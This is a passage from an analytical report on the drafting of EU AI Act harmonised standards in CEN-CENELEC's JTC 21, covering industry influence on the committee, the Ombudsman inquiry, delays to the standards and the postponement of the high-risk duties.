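Industry's share also depends on who counts as "independent". A self-employed consultant may choose that label on a questionnaire, while Corporate Europe Observatory would have put the same person under consultancies. In its sample, 78 of 143 people, a majority, belonged to corporations or consultancies. If seven of the 24 consultants called themselves independent, the number would fall to 71, just under half. If all 24 did, it would fall to 54, or 38%.

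Settling the matter would require a list of each expert's employer and, for consultants, their clients. The questionnaire's results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, so the public cannot check the categories. Even a complete list would count a person who drafts every week the same as one who rarely attends.

### The case for industry's role

The European Commission argues that industry belongs at the centre of this work. Turning legal duties into technical specifications takes specialised knowledge, and companies are the main users of those specifications. A logging standard that engineers cannot implement would protect nobody. These reasons justify a large industry presence, but they do not justify a single firm speaking through several delegations without disclosing it.

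The Commission also points to ETUC, which has led the inclusiveness group since January 2023, and to Small Business Standards, which convenes the working group that drafted the replacement for 42001. Corporate Europe Observatory treats convenors from Huawei or NVIDIA as powerful, and by the same reasoning Small Business Standards has real influence. That influence offsets the power of large firms more than that of industry as a whole, since small AI companies also have to follow the rules.

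Other groups have also joined, including 5Rights, which works for children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of public equality bodies. The Commission believes that far more experts in law and fundamental rights take part than in standards work for other product safety laws. That may well be true, but earlier product standards had much less to do with fundamental rights, so the comparison sets a low bar.

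The average annual grants to the four Annex III organisations add up to about €4.2 million for all their work on standards. According to the European Commission, this funding grew between 2015 and 2023 and covers most of their costs, though long procedures and a lack of specialised skills still hold them back. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending the meetings and consolidating feedback is a full-time job. An unnamed non-profit expert needed nine months to get access to the documents. A multinational can assign several employees to the same work, and Hallensleben agreed that large corporations usually have more resources even when non-profits "mobilise everything they can".

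### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 the campaigners asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. They complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July, and on 28 August the Commission answered that it did not hold the documents. The complaint, case 1974/2025/MIK, relied on court rulings that harmonised standards form part of EU law. It asked the Commission to do four things:

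- publish the experts' affiliations;
- make consultants declare their interests and clients;
- publish minutes and working documents;
- improve the balance of interests.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contained 13 questions for the Commission. She noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the case law.

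In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail. It said that about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail, the structure and how the standards fitted together. But it refused to release preparatory documents, arguing that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal and that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

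The Commission also rejected treating JTC 21 like one of its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude the companies that build AI systems, and much of the expertise with them. This is a sound objection to banning conflicts of interest but not to disclosing them, since an engineer can name an employer and stay on the committee. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

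Anjinho was not satisfied on that point. She wrote in the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court of Justice had ruled on access to finished standards but not on whether the public may see minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of demanding more openness.

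Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary of the decision in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, subjects their work to "meaningful substantive review" before approval, and is working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. The European Ombudsman's announcement two days later put that request in its title, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

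The decision clears the Commission of administrative failure. It does not determine whether industry dominates JTC 21, because the Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, not private standards bodies. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission. The EU could make disclosure compulsory by amending the regulation on standardisation. The Commission had proposed changes to the standard-setting rules on 6 October. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), they would widen participation for smaller firms and allow other standards organisations to contribute. Adding small firms to the committees would dilute the influence of the largest companies but increase industry's share of the seats.

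## Why the standards came late and what the delay changed, 2023 to December 2026

Adding participants to a committee can slow agreement, and the AI standards were already late when the Commission proposed its changes. CEN and CENELEC had until April 2025 to deliver standards in all ten areas of the request. They published the first, on quality management systems, in July 2026. In early December it was still the only AI Act standard known to be referenced in the Official Journal, the step that creates the presumption of conformity.

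### Promised and actual delivery

| Date | Event | Delivery date promised or set |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission adopts its request | April 2025 |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report "significant delays" to the Commission | – |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC tell the press that the work will continue into 2026 | 2026 |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission replaces the request | 31 August 2025 |
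| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard | – |

The European Commission set the August 2025 deadline in June 2025, when it adopted the final version of its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215*. It had sent out the draft for comment by 11 February. Press reports often treat August 2025 as the original deadline, and *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) did so in April, before the Commission had set that date.

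The August deadline was unrealistic from the start. It gave CEN and CENELEC less than ten weeks, while the two ballots on a standard normally take at least 20, and both organisations had already said they would need until 2026. The European Commission's new request also required progress reports every three months and was set to expire on 28 February 2027. If the remaining standards arrive at the end of 2026, they will be only two months ahead of that date.

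The European Commission learned the state of the drafts in February 2025, two months before the first deadline, when it reviewed them against the checklist planned for the final assessment. Faults in how the standards fit together take a long time to fix. If the definition of harm in the risk management standard changes, for example, the texts on data quality and human oversight may have to change too. When the Commission relied on outside consultants, it often found such faults only once a standard was ready for citation. The February review probably added work, but it may have prevented a longer delay later.

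EN 18286, the quality management standard, shows roughly how long the last stages take. CEN's *prEN 18286* (2026), the catalogue entry for the draft, dates the start of the public enquiry to 30 October 2025, and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the entry for the finished text, dates the end of the formal vote to 11 June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and the Commission cited it on 14 October, 50 weeks after the enquiry began. At the same speed, a draft that entered enquiry on 5 December 2026 would reach the Official Journal around 19 November 2027, about two weeks before the first high-risk duties begin.

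EN 18286 mainly serves Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants can use it to organise its checks and records, but the firm still has no cited standard for how much remaining bias is "acceptable" under Article 9. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) nonetheless announced, "This standard changes everything." The consumer organisation ANEC also welcomed the standard, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC's experts had contributed from the beginning.

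### Compared with other standards

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the first of the standards, almost 38 months after the request. The original deadline had allowed only 23 months. Philippe Saint-Aubin estimated that a standard takes two to five years, so by this rough measure EN 18286 took a normal amount of time and the original deadline was unusually short.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, is a closer comparison. The European Commission requested standards for it in *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), and the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first of them to 18 November 2026.

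| | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Request for standards | 22 May 2023 | 3 February 2025 |
| Adoption of the law | 13 June 2024 | 23 October 2024 |
| First standard | 12 July 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| Time from request | 38 months | 21½ months |
| Time from adoption of the law | 25 months | 25 months |

The AI standard took much longer than the other standard counting from the request, but equally long counting from the adoption of the law. This suggests that the early request gained the Commission little time, though one pair of standards is thin evidence, and the comparison can't be extended to the AI standards still to come.

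Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, lists worse delays. The revision of the European cement standard has been under way for more than ten years. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive outside assessment instead of assessing their own products. These examples are a fair defence of JTC 21, but also an argument against making new laws depend so heavily on harmonised standards.

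### Why the work took longer than planned

The dates support the explanation that the Commission requested the standards before the law was ready. Amirifar and Collot, who work for CEN and CENELEC, point out that the request came before the Act was adopted. For more than half of the original 23 months, the drafters worked from a proposal that could still change. After the Act was final, the Commission took another year to issue a request that matched it.

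However, waiting for the final text would not have solved the problem. The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, less than 26 months after the Act was adopted, and EN 18286 alone took 25 months from adoption. The EU's legislators had allowed too little time for standards in ten areas, regardless of when the Commission sent its request.

There is also good evidence that the subject was new. Smith writes that the Commission wanted standards in areas with "no existing state of the art", and the Commission called the matters "technically complex and novel" when it extended the deadline. Even for quality management, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. JTC 21 therefore learned a year into a two-year schedule that it could not simply adopt that standard.

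Smith also blames the difficulty of reaching consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Nobody has published figures on how long particular disagreements lasted, so the resulting delay is hard to estimate. CEN and CENELEC evidently considered it a problem, because in October 2025 they gave the latest drafts to a smaller group.

CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts for their time. Saint-Aubin estimates that they spend two to ten hours a month on each standard, which comes to between 46 and 230 hours over the original 23 months, or at most about six working weeks. Editors presumably spend more, but their employers can call them back to other work at any time.

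The allegation that some firms deliberately delayed the work has the weakest support, because Corporate Europe Observatory's sources made it only anonymously. Some firms benefited when the EU later postponed the high-risk duties, which gives them a possible motive but is not evidence that they acted on it. Other firms lost money preparing for duties without knowing what the standards would require.

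### The emergency measures of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise their committees, met on 14–16 October 2025 and adopted two exceptional measures. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups received them "for information and final comments", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The boards also decided that a draft with a positive result in the public enquiry could be published without a formal vote.

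The decision goes further than CEN's ordinary rule on skipping the vote because it settles in advance that comments from the enquiry must wait for the next version. This can save a lot of time. For EN 18286, 20 weeks passed between the end of the enquiry and the end of the formal vote.

The emergency procedure weakens consensus. Suppose a draft on bias requires providers to record only the average rejection rate, and an equality body notices the flaw during the enquiry. Under the usual procedure, JTC 21 could correct the text before the formal vote. Under the emergency procedure, if enough countries approve the draft, CEN and CENELEC publish it with the flaw. If the Commission then cites it, providers can rely on the flawed test until a new version replaces it. A national body that wants to change one clause must vote against the whole standard and accept the blame for further delay.

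CEN-CENELEC answers that the measures are temporary, that it consulted the Annex III organisations, and that the enquiry remains open to all national members and other interested parties. It also promises that JTC 21 will start work on the next versions immediately after publication. These are real safeguards, and the Commission can still refuse to cite a bad text. But CEN-CENELEC has given no date for finishing the next versions, and the first of the original standards took more than three years.

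### The postponement of the high-risk duties

The EU changed the law before most of the standards were ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved both start dates for the high-risk duties:

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
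| Products under the safety laws listed in its Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied. Its recitals list delays in standards, common specifications, guidance and the creation of national authorities among the reasons for the postponement. CEN and CENELEC are responsible only for the standards. The Commission issues common specifications and guidelines, and the member states set up their own authorities, so the standards bodies deserve only part of the blame.

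The European Commission had asked for the change in November 2025. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cited consultations that included 513 responses to a call for evidence and 106 from small and medium-sized firms. It reported broad support for simpler rules and lower compliance costs, with some disagreement about individual measures. The Commission did no impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

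The Commission also expected the Act's effect on fundamental rights to stay the same, since the proposal did not change the requirements. This ignores the delay in applying them. A job applicant whom biased software rejects in January 2027 does not have the protection of the high-risk duties, which would have applied by then under the old dates.

The Commission itself provided an argument against postponement. In April 2025 its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the standards "are not mandatory" and that providers could develop high-risk systems without them, as Kroet reported in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*. The duties could therefore legally have started on time. Regnier added that standards would make compliance "much easier", which is the practical reason to wait, especially for small firms.

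The Commission originally planned for the duties to start once standards or other support were available, or on a final cut-off date at the latest. A slow committee could then have delayed the law until that date, which would have given companies on the committee a reason to be slow. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead. This removes the direct incentive, although companies may still hope that another delay in the standards will lead to another postponement of the duties.

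Some effects of the postponement will last beyond the new dates. Under the Act's grace period, a type and model of system already on the market when the duties begin can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. If the firm with the ranking software sells its first copy to a private employer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to other private employers in 2028. Under the old dates, it would have had to sell the first copy before August 2026. Firms that often redesign their software will benefit less.

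The delay also affects standards that the Commission has not yet requested. The European Parliament and Council want the Commission to request further standards for products that fall under both the AI Act and another safety law, such as medical devices with AI components. Those standards should build on AI standards cited in the Official Journal, so they cannot be finished until the missing AI standards are.

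### Alternatives to waiting

The Commission could have written common specifications itself. By September 2025 CEN and CENELEC had missed their deadline, which is one of the grounds for doing so under Article 41. But their promise of standards by the end of 2026 made it harder to show that no standard was likely to be cited within a reasonable period.

In February 2026 the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage". It said it valued the consensus and technical knowledge behind standards, and would reconsider if the finished ones proved inadequate. This meant the Commission did not have to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable, a decision that JTC 21's experts also avoid. It also gave CEN and CENELEC less reason to worry about missing another deadline.

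Guidelines are easier to produce because they do not need approval from the national standards bodies. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 listed twelve sets, including one on the practical application of the high-risk requirements. Unlike a cited standard, guidelines create no presumption of conformity. They can also come late. The European Parliament and Council gave the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale, only three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

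For general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, the EU used a code of practice. Independent experts drafted it for the AI Office, and the Commission published it in July 2025, a year before EN 18286. Although this procedure was faster, critics still complained of industry influence, saying that the companies developing the models had privileged access to the drafting. The code also has less legal force, because model providers may rely on it to show compliance but gain no presumption of conformity. Its drafters had a narrower task too, since they were writing for developers of broadly similar models, while JTC 21's standards have to work for recruitment software, medical devices and border control systems.
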